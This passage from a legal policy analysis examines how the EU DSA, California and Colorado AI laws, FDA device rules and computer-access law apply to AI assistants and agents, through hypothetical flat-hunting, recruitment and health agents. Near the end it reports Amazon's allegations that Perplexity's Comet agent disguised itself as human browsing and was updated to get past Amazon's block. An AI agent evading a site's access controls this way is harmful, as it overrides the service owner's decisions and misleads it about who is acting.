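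Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer a less ambitious route to wide supervision. Article 34 of the DSA requires a designated company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function might be one. Even if it isn't, the assessment would have to consider how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and therefore how the model behind it works. This seems the strongest argument for wide supervision, because the same model writes answers with and without search. OpenAI could hardly assess whether the model distorts election news without examining it. However, an audit of the model is different from a duty to reduce the risks of every private conversation, and the designation leaves open whether OpenAI has that duty.

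### Why the Commission did not call it a platform

The Commission could have considered the other label, online platform. Platforms have a safe harbour, which means they normally aren't liable for illegal content that their users upload. Stan points out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, but OpenAI's model writes them.

Lorente and Gardhouse accept this about the answers but find platform features elsewhere in ChatGPT. It stores users' prompts, which in their view makes it a hosting service. Paying users can also publish custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents that other users can search for. Custom GPTs resemble the user-made characters that Doubao and Qwen withdrew in China, and they fit the definition of platform content quite well. The number of people in the EU who use them is unknown,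 so it is unclear whether this part of ChatGPT would reach the 45-million-user threshold.

Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT a "hybrid" because it is partly a search engine and partly a platform, and they argue that OpenAI should assess the risks of both. But the Commission uses the word for a chatbot that also searches, and puts it in a single legal category.

A chatbot's legal category can also depend on where the company puts it. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is on X. The Commission could examine Grok through X's existing designation as a platform, and it opened an investigation in January 2026. Two assistants that give the same answer to the same question can thus be covered by the DSA through different categories,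 and a smaller standalone chatbot may have none of the very large services' duties.

The DSA's categories fit an agent's actions even less well. When ChatGPT finds a hotel, it returns search results. If it then fills in the booking form and pays, it is neither returning results nor storing and publishing information for the user. The Commission could perhaps examine the booking function as a related system, but none of the categories describes it.

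### Stacking by action and by service type

The recruitment agent's legal duties depend on which abilities its maker includes. If the company removes the ranking and leaves only the calendar, the agent is no longer in the high-risk class, and if a recruiter makes the decisions, Article 22 no longer applies. The duties do not depend on the number of users, so a firm that hires three people a year has to consider most of the same laws as a multinational. That is a heavy burden for a small firm, but it ties the duties closely to the possible harm.

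ChatGPT's duties under the DSA depend on its legal category and its size. OpenAI could add a dozen tools without changing either or needing a new designation each time, although it would have to assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on the service's risks. This requires less paperwork than a list of actions would. But the Commission took ten months to act on a user figure already far above the threshold, whereas the GDPR applies to a recruitment agent from the first CV it processes.

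Both kinds of stacking can occur in one product. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* (2026) describes the designation as a second layer of supervision on top of the AI Act. Some of the work done to comply with the DSA should also count under the AI Act. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model inside a very large service is presumed to meet the Act's systemic-risk duties if the company manages those risks under the DSA. But an employer who uses ChatGPT to rank applicants triggers the recruitment rules however the service is classified under the DSA, and OpenAI's risk assessment as a search engine will not fulfil the employer's duties.

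## US states: one assistant under laws for chatbots, generators and automated decisions

US states have passed most of the country's AI-specific laws, and they mostly divide them by product. California has separate rules for companion chatbots, customer service chatbots, synthetic media generators and automated decisions. Colorado's main AI law covers automated decisions. (Laws on developers of the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have different triggers.) Four of these regimes could apply to the flat-hunting assistant, and legislators rewrote three of them between May and September 2026.

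### Companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers AI systems with a natural language interface that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It lists humanlike features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" as ways of meeting those needs. It sets no minimum number of users. Coverage depends on what the chatbot can do, whereas the Chinese measures on humanlike services require sustained emotional interaction. Nearly any assistant built on a modern language model can console someone, so the California law's exclusions matter a great deal.

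The law excludes three kinds of product:

- bots "used only" for customer service, a company's own operations, productivity and analysis tied to source information, internal research or technical help
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions

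A mid-2025 draft analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had one exclusion, for customer service bots. The legislature later widened the list, but Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* still warned that the definition might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. The word "only" in the customer service exclusion supports this concern, because a bot that answers billing questions and also keeps lonely customers company is not used only for customer service.

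Most of the duties began on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, they apply to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to users, not just its developer. These operators must have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. From July 2027 they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

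On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which uses the same definition and adds protections for children. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's copy of the text, the default settings for users under 18 prevent the chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations or sending push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An operator must either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

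Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes the older duties towards known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. It sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties may lapse in January, before most of the new ones start in July.

A separate law now covers customer service bots, which SB 243 excludes. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 28 September. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot and let them ask for a person. The business must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes, or else make an appointment within one business day.

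### Generators of synthetic media

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942. A 2025 amendment postponed the start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms and for makers of cameras and recorders. The Act originally covered only generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, removed that threshold with immediate effect. According to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, a "covered provider" is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public can use in California.

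The provider must put a latent disclosure into the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters, as far as this is technically feasible. This hidden data gives the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the data. A system that writes text counts as generative AI, but as TechInformed, a technology news site, noted before the amendment, the disclosure duties apply only to images, video and audio.

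The original Act also required providers to offer users the option of a visible or audible label. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000 dropped this requirement. California now relies on hidden marks that software can check, while China's labelling measures require both kinds. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

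### Automated decisions in California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy act, and its rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) cover more than AI. The rules define ADMT as technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Some commenters feared that deleting the term "AI" from the draft would let companies claim their AI was exempt. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, including AI.

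The duties apply when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision about a consumer, for example on housing, employment, education or finance. Consumers then have the right to be notified, to learn how the technology reached the decision and, in some cases, to opt out. The agency's board approved the rules in July 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. The privacy act covers only larger businesses, mainly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or those that trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households.

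"Substantially replace" means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that decisions with human involvement fall outside the definition. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's earlier proposal, *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, was much broader. It also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, which would have included most ranked lists that a person consults.

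Colorado began with an approach closer to the EU's. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. On 27 April 2026, a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, so the 2024 law never took effect.

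Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a challenge by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. These include decisions on housing, employment, lending, insurance, education and health care, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), which lists predictions, recommendations and classifications among the tools' outputs. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes duties of notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the state attorney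 general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

### A plain version of the assistant

Suppose the company offers a text-only version of its assistant in both states. This version has no name or personality and remembers only the nurse's search criteria between sessions.

| What the assistant does | Closest state law | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for flats and ranks them | Both states' rules on automated decisions | No, because the ranking helps the nurse choose and decides nothing about her |
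| Writes to landlords | AI Transparency Act | No disclosure, because the duty leaves out text |
| Chats with her about the move | SB 243 | Probably not, as a productivity tool, but "only" leaves room for doubt |
| Books viewings | None | No |
| Pays the deposit | None | No |

The four regimes impose almost no duties on the plain assistant, so they don't cover a mistaken payment. Chinese law doesn't cover one either, and EU law mostly doesn't. An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something, "among other things", so it might restrict the letters to landlords.

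SB 1119 comes closest to a rule about the user's money, because it requires operators to assess risks that include foreseeable financial harm. But it protects only children who use companion chatbots. A seventeen-year-old student looking for a room might argue that a confirmation step before payment was one of the "protective design features" the law requires. She could sue if she had lost more than $1,000, but the nurse, as an adult, could not sue under this law.

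### Adding memory and a personality

Now the company gives the assistant a name, a warm manner and a memory of everything the nurse tells it. On Tuesday it asks how Monday's night shift went. The assistant closely fits SB 243's definition, and the company could hardly argue that people use it only for productivity. SB 243 therefore applies, even though the assistant does the same work on flats as before.

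From July 2027, if the company chose not to determine users' ages, SB 1119 would require it to treat the nurse like a child until it actually knew that she was an adult. The assistant would lose its memory of their conversations and could not send her a push notification when a suitable flat appeared. The company would almost certainly check ages instead, so the assistant's friendliness would lead a flat-hunting service to run age checks.

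SB 1119 separates memory that makes an assistant useful from memory that makes it a companion. It restricts the use of earlier conversations in later ones, but not the use of information needed to "enable user preferences". The nurse's rent limit and the location of her hospital are probably preferences, but her Monday night shift isn't.

Removing the assistant's memory would not clearly end the duties. SB 243 mentions a lasting relationship after the words "including by", so such a relationship may be only one example of how a chatbot meets social needs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's companion law refers to retained user history and unsolicited prompts, while SB 243 does not. A company that deleted its assistant's memory would therefore have a better argument in New York that its duties had ended. In California, merely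 turning the memory off in the settings would help even less than deleting it, because the definition depends on whether the chatbot is "able" to sustain a relationship.

### Adding a voice generator

Next, the assistant phones landlords who do not reply. The AI Transparency Act can then apply, because it covers generated audio, including synthetic speech. If the company built the voice generator itself, it is a covered provider regardless of how many users it has. Before 30 September 2026, a company with few users would have been exempt.

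If the company licenses the generator, the supplier must make the disclosures and notify the company of its obligations. If the supplier learns that the company has altered the generator so that it no longer complies, the supplier has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The company then has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it. The supplier doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so it might not notice if a company disabled the marks.

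None of this tells the landlord that he is talking to software. As with China's implicit labels, he would have to record the call and upload the recording to the right company's tool to find the mark. The company could also argue that marking a live call isn't technically feasible.

SB 243 might instead require the company to give the landlord a spoken notice. Its disclosure duty protects "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot", who need not be the user. On a literal reading, if the assistant's memory and personality make it a companion chatbot, the company must tell any landlord who would otherwise mistake it for a human that it is a machine. Whether the landlord is told would then depend on how friendly the assistant is to the nurse. A court might avoid this result by reading "person" as "user", but the drafters used both words in the same section.

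If the company took the voice away, the Transparency Act's disclosure duty would have nothing to mark, and SB 243 would apply as before.

### Letting a landlord screen tenants

A letting agency now uses the same model to score applicants and recommend whom to accept. If only its staff use the tool, SB 243 does not apply, because it excludes bots used only for a business's operations. The Transparency Act does not require disclosure for a list of scores. The laws on automated decisions do apply, because the tool influences who gets a home.

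Suppose 60 people apply for one flat. The model ranks them, and a clerk studies the first five files and picks a tenant.

Under California's rules, the clerk's work probably counts as human involvement for the five applicants. The other 55 are like the job applicants whose CVs the recruiter never opens. The ranking arguably made the decision about them, so they would have rights to notice and an explanation. If the clerk read all 60 files and had the authority and knowledge to disagree with the ranking, the rules would no longer apply. They would not apply in any case to a landlord with a handful of flats, because the business would be too small for the privacy act to cover.

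Colorado's law would probably apply to all 60 applicants from January 2027, however carefully the clerk worked, because a score that ranks someone twelfth can influence a decision without making it. Any dispute would be about whether the scores "materially" influenced the decision. They would not have if the clerk had chosen a tenant before opening them. As of June 2026, the attorney general had not issued the rules that should clarify such points, according to GLACIS (2026), a compliance company's guide.

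| The clerk's part in the decision | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the model's choice without looking | Applies | Applies |
| Studies the five highest-ranked files | Arguably applies to the other 55 | Applies |
| Studies all 60 files alongside the scores | Does not apply | Applies if the scores mattered |
| Chooses before seeing the scores | Does not apply | Does not apply |

California's test resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, which also depends on whether a person really decides. Colorado's is closer to the EU AI Act, where adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class. Both states list housing among the decisions they cover, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses omits private renting. A rental applicant whom an agency's software ranks badly may therefore have clearer rights in Colorado than in Ireland.

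### Federal attempts to override state laws

The US Constitution lets federal law override, or pre-empt, state law. An executive order of 11 December 2025 challenged state AI laws, the Justice Department set up a task force to fight them in court, and in March 2026 the White House published a legislative proposal. GLACIS points out that a president's order cannot pre-empt a state statute, that only Congress or a court can, and that neither had done so by June. Colorado's own legislature replaced the 2024 law, although the lawsuit had already stopped its enforcement.

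The federal government's preferences have since moved further from California's. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) contrasts the governor's September decisions on dozens of AI and privacy bills with a Washington meeting where AI executives endorsed President Trump's preference for industry self-regulation. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a statute pre-empting the state laws, so companies should plan for the January and July 2027 dates, though xAI's case could still delay Colorado's date.

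On 29 September 2026, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The order doesn't affect the flat-hunting assistant, because SB 243 and the Transparency Act have their own definition of AI and California's rules on automated decisions don't depend on the term. Readers could mistakenly take "Super Intelligence" in a federal document to mean only systems that outperform people, when it also includes a program that sorts flats by rent.

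### The case for laws by product type

A law about one product can respond to a harm that people recognise. SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he had received tips from ChatGPT before his death. Legislators could then specify the conduct they wanted to stop, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from taking breaks or claiming to be conscious. Anyone with a test account can check whether a session ends after an hour. OpenAI supported the bill.

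Narrow laws may also survive better. SB 243 took effect less than three months after the governor signed it, while Colorado spent two years on a broad law that never applied to any decision. The comparison is suggestive at most, because Colorado's law also faced a federal lawsuit and strong industry opposition. The Transparency Act is a product-type law too, yet it took effect months late and the legislature rewrote it eight weeks after that.

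Complying with several of these laws at once takes less work than complying with each separately. SB 1119 lets an operator reuse a risk assessment or audit done for another law if the scope is substantially similar, and assess comparable chatbots together.

### The case against

Opponents object that each product law uses its own terms. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes another September measure, SB 947, which forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers and requires a human to corroborate the output when employers rely on it "primarily". Newsom signed it on 30 September. A company selling one scoring tool to landlords and employers in California and Colorado must therefore understand "solely", "primarily", "substantially replace" and "materially influence", and the way one clerk uses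 the tool could satisfy some of these tests and fail others.

The industry also objects that state laws differ from one another and from emerging international standards. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two other California laws, both on AI auditors, because a state-specific regime could add to regulatory fragmentation. This argument is strongest for technical formats, where one national standard would be cheaper, and weaker for a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, since the same sentence could satisfy every state.

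Specific numbers can also be wrong. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, criticised an early version of AB 1609 that gave businesses five minutes to connect a customer to a person. The legislature corrected this before the bill became law, and the final version allows 15 minutes or an appointment.

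The harder objection, which also applies to China's humanlike measures, is that the law is triggered by how an assistant interacts with its user, regardless of what it can cost them. SB 243 does not mention payments. California could keep its method of writing specific duties and add one to ask before spending a user's money, which would be as specific as the one-hour limit. But the payment itself would have to trigger that duty, whatever kind of product made it.

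## US medical device law: judging software function by function

US medical device law has had a rule for partly regulated software since 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before companies may sell them, judges each function of a product separately. If a hospital program books appointments and also detects tumours on scans, the FDA regulates the detection as a device but not the booking. A software function is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Much of the EU AI Act also relies on intended purpose, but the US rule applies that test to one function at a time.

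### Excluded functions and mixed products

Congress wrote this rule into the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, excludes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device:

- administrative support for a health care facility, such as scheduling and billing
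- encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease
- electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart
- storage, transfer and display of test results
- some decision support for health care professionals

The exclusions for patient records and test results end where the software starts to interpret them.

Many products combine excluded functions with device functions. The FDA cannot regulate an excluded function as a device merely because the same product also has a device function. But when reviewing the device function, the agency may assess how the excluded function affects it.

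The FDA can also withdraw an exclusion for records, test results or decision support if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comments and issue a final order. Congress did not extend this power to administrative or lifestyle software. This process is more orderly than the reclassifications in earlier sections, because the regulator announces the change and companies can object before it is final.

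### Reviewing one function and checking the rest

The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), a non-binding guidance document, defines a function as "a distinct purpose of the product". A program that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions, regardless of how its code is organised. The FDA reviews the function that needs approval or clearance and calls the rest "other functions". These include the excluded functions, as well as low-risk device functions that the FDA exempts from review or for which it chooses not to enforce its requirements.

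The FDA asks the company to separate the device function from the others as far as possible, for instance by partitioning code and data. The company then assesses whether each other function affects the safety or effectiveness of the device function, for example by supplying data for a critical calculation or by sharing code, memory or a screen with it. If an effect could increase risk or worsen performance, the application should describe the hazard, the safeguards and the test results.

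One of the FDA's hypothetical products diagnoses brain injury from the brain's electrical signals and an electronic questionnaire. The FDA would not evaluate the questionnaire itself, but the company would have to show that the diagnostic software can detect inaccurate answers. Another is a cosmetic device that delivers energy to the body and has an app that uploads treatment records. The app can't transmit during a treatment, so it doesn't affect the device function, and the company need not submit anything about it.

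A product can therefore reach the market with functions that the FDA never assessed, and the FDA intends to make this clear in its public summaries. The company must still report injuries, and it must report a death that the product may have contributed to even if it can't tell which function was responsible. When it updates a function that the FDA didn't assess, it has to check whether the change could significantly affect the device function. A harmful effect may require a new application.

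### The 2026 guidance on decision support and wellness

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two documents that help to draw the line between devices and other software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, interprets the exclusion for decision support. Software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace (a recording of the heart's electrical activity).
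- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a doctor's notes or a single blood test result.
- It supports a health care professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is a device. So is software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, because a doctor has too little time to check its output. Software that offers one specific answer normally fails the condition about judgement. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

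The second document covers low-risk general wellness products, which the FDA does not examine. In *Refresh on General Wellness*, FDA staff slides on the revision, Roberts and Deoras (2026) explain that a wristband may estimate blood pressure and tell its wearer that seeing a professional may help. But the notification may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued both revisions without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner at the time presented the revisions as a way to promote innovation in AI. Neither document discusses agents.

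### A health agent with four functions

Suppose a doctor uses an AI agent to help with a patient who complains of tiredness and thirst. The agent summarises the patient's records, suggests diabetes, orders a blood test and texts the patient an appointment reminder.

| Function | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the records for the doctor | Not a device | Interpreting a raw ECG trace or a scan |
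| Suggests a diagnosis to the doctor | Not a device, if the doctor can check its basis | An emergency, or sending the suggestion to the patient |
| Orders a blood test without approval | Probably a device | A doctor choosing the test from a list |
| Reminds the patient of the appointment | Not a device | Advising him about his condition |

The summary is the easiest to classify, since the FDA lists patient data reports and summaries among its examples of excluded functions.

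The diagnosis is harder because of the independent review condition. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It remains a device because the doctor can't see exactly which information the software considered, which variables drove the recommendation, or enough detail about the training data. A large language model might well fail the condition for the same reasons. It can write a persuasive explanation of why the patient has diabetes, but that explanation may not describe what produced the suggestion.

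A company could reply that the doctor can judge the suggestion without knowing how the model works, as long as the agent shows her the patient's symptoms, his last glucose result and the relevant clinical guideline. That is a good argument for a common illness with clear guidelines, but a weaker one when the agent combines dozens of details from a long record. The FDA also recommends a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm.

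None of the FDA's examples covers software that places an order itself. The guidance does not treat software as a device if it only lists possible tests for a doctor to choose from, but an agent that orders a test without approval replaces the doctor's judgement at that step. The exclusion then no longer applies, and choosing a diagnostic test looks like a use in diagnosis. Device law therefore probably covers the health agent's most consequential step, because it classifies software functions by their purpose. AI rules, by contrast, mostly missed the deposit, which was the most consequential step in the flat-hunting example. Device law protects only health, though, so it would not cover the agent billing the patient twice for the test, which is an administrative function.

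The reminder stays outside the device rules as long as it concerns only the appointment. If the text adds that the patient's sugar level suggests diabetes and he should change his diet, it gives him medical advice. A reminder to take a prescribed drug falls in between, because it concerns treatment and so doesn't fit the lifestyle exclusion, but the FDA does not enforce the device rules for many low-risk functions.

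### When one model performs every function

The FDA's method suits the health agent well if the company builds it as four separate programs. The FDA reviews the ordering program, and it may also examine how the summary and the suggested diagnosis affect the order. Suppose the program orders the wrong test for 4% of patients when the summary is complete and for 30% when the summary omits something important. If one summary in ten has such an omission, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. A company that tested the ordering program only on complete summaries would report 4%. The reminder goes out after the order and doesn't affect it, so the FDA can ignore the reminder.

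With a single agent, most of these partitions disappear. One model performs all four functions, so they share nearly all their code, and each step can draw on the agent's record of everything before it. Even the reminder can affect later steps. If the patient replies that he can't come on Thursday and that his foot has gone numb, his reply enters the record and may change which test the agent orders next.

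The sequence isn't fixed either. An agent can run four functions in 24 different orders if it uses each once, and in 4^10 = 1,048,576 if it takes ten steps and can repeat functions. Most of those sequences would be pointless, and a company need not test them all. But unlike the maker of the cosmetic device, it can't easily promise that two functions will never interact.

The four functions still exist in law because the FDA defines them by purpose, but nobody can review one without looking at the others. The 2020 guidance still applies to the agent, since the FDA foresaw products whose functions can't be separated and asks their makers to explain the dependencies and add controls. But the agent's functions share almost all the resources the guidance asks about, so reviewing the ordering function means reviewing nearly the whole agent.

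The exclusions also lose much of their practical value. A company can normally improve a summary program without involving the FDA. If the same model also orders tests, an update meant to shorten the summaries might change the orders too, so the company would have to assess every update for that effect.

The FDA does not regulate a general-purpose computer or phone merely because medical software runs on it, and considers only the platform's effect on that software. I don't think the health agent's language model is a comparable platform, because the model supplies the diagnosis, while a phone only runs the diagnostic software.

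A company can restore some separation between functions through the agent's tools. It could block the ordering tool until a doctor signs, start each diagnosis from a fresh record with selected inputs, and use a different model for reminders. These limits reduce the agent's freedom to choose its next step, which is part of its appeal, but that seems reasonable for medical orders. The signature might also mean the ordering function no longer counts as a device. If no device function remained, the FDA would have no device review in which to examine the summary or the diagnosis.

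The European Commission's draft guidelines instead assess linked AI systems as a whole. That approach would put the health agent's summary, diagnosis and order in one class with one set of duties. The FDA starts with the device function and then considers whatever affects it. For four separate programs, the FDA's method regulates the harmless ones less, while the whole-system method is harder to evade by splitting up the task. For a single model that does everything, the two methods lead to much the same review.

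### The FDA on generative and agentic devices

The FDA has not yet had to settle this question for a product on sale. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, although consumer tools were spreading.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health on 6 November 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations*, the FDA acknowledged at the meeting that its processes for static devices are hard to apply to rapidly changing AI. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none for mental health conditions.

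On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions, some about agentic systems. The web page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a framework that rates a function on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, from giving non-directive information, to directing an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to full autonomy. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The health agent's summary would sit near the bottom of the independence scale and its unapproved order near the top.

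According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the framework still rates functions, but the FDA seems aware that a function's rating may change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA notes that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and raises questions about systems that become more directive during a conversation. For example, the health agent might begin by giving a doctor three possible diagnoses and, after several follow-up questions from her, tell her which test to order. The function would then have moved up the scale without any change by the company.

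The FDA is also considering tests modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A company would test its product against benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical conditions, perhaps by running it silently alongside real care. The FDA would evaluate the final product that users see, which suits an agent better than testing each part alone. Lenz is unsure, however, whether the new terminology would clarify or confuse matters when a company builds generative AI into a device with several functions.

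Developers of general-purpose models might be able to file information about them for the FDA to consult during reviews. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants the framework to exclude functions that are not legally devices. Section 520(o) supports that request. The FDA can easily grant it for a separate billing program, but much less easily when the same model writes the excluded summary and orders the test.

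Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a more basic objection from some legal experts, who question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. The FDA has nonetheless made AI one of its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, as *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October.

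## Agents that operate other companies' services: Amazon v. Perplexity and the Doubao phone

An agent often has to work inside another company's software, and the rules on content, companions and high-risk uses barely address this. The flat-hunting assistant can't book a viewing or pay a deposit without using a landlord's booking page or a payment service, whose owner may not want it there. Two disputes have tested what such an owner can do. In November 2025 Amazon sued the American AI company Perplexity over a browser that shops for its users. A month later ByteDance launched a phone whose Doubao assistant could operate other companies' apps, and within days several of China's largest apps had blocked it.

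### How an agent uses a customer's login

Software can use an online service in two ways. It can connect through an interface that the service's owner built for programs, such as an MCP server, which offers only the functions the owner chose. Or it can operate the screens designed for people, which requires no cooperation from the owner.

Suppose the nurse asks an agent in her browser to buy moving boxes from Amazon.

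1. She has already logged in, so her browser holds a small file, a cookie, that links its requests to her account.
2. The agent takes a screenshot and sends it, with her instruction, to a model on its maker's servers.
3. The model finds the search box in the image and returns an instruction to click there and type "moving boxes".
4. The browser clicks and types, and Amazon's servers receive a request from her computer with her cookie attached.
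5. The agent takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until it has placed the order.

The agent doesn't need the user's password for any of this. Perplexity's browser, Comet, works much like this. The Doubao assistant had wider access because ByteDance built it into the phone's operating system. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, writes that it could access the whole screen and the content of every app, and could tap as if it were the user.

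Websites usually sort their visitors into users, bots and scrapers. A user is a person with an account who has accepted the terms. A bot acts for no customer, or pretends to be many customers at once. A scraper copies pages in bulk, often without logging in. The agent buying boxes acts for a real customer, who asked for the boxes and will pay for them. But a program decides where to click, as with a bot, and images of the pages go to another company, as with a scraper.

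A shop can't easily resolve this from its own traffic, because the request in step 4 comes from the customer's usual computer and account. Amazon alleged that it couldn't distinguish Comet's activity from a person's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

### Amazon's complaint

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its website. An agent can identify itself through the user-agent string, text that a browser sends to name its software. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon refused Perplexity permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent.

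PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* sets out Amazon's allegations about what followed, which no trial has tested. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September.

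Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in northern California on 4 November 2025, accusing it of disguising automated activity as human browsing (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, 2025). The suit relied on two computer access laws. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking statute that also allows civil suits, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, defines access more broadly.

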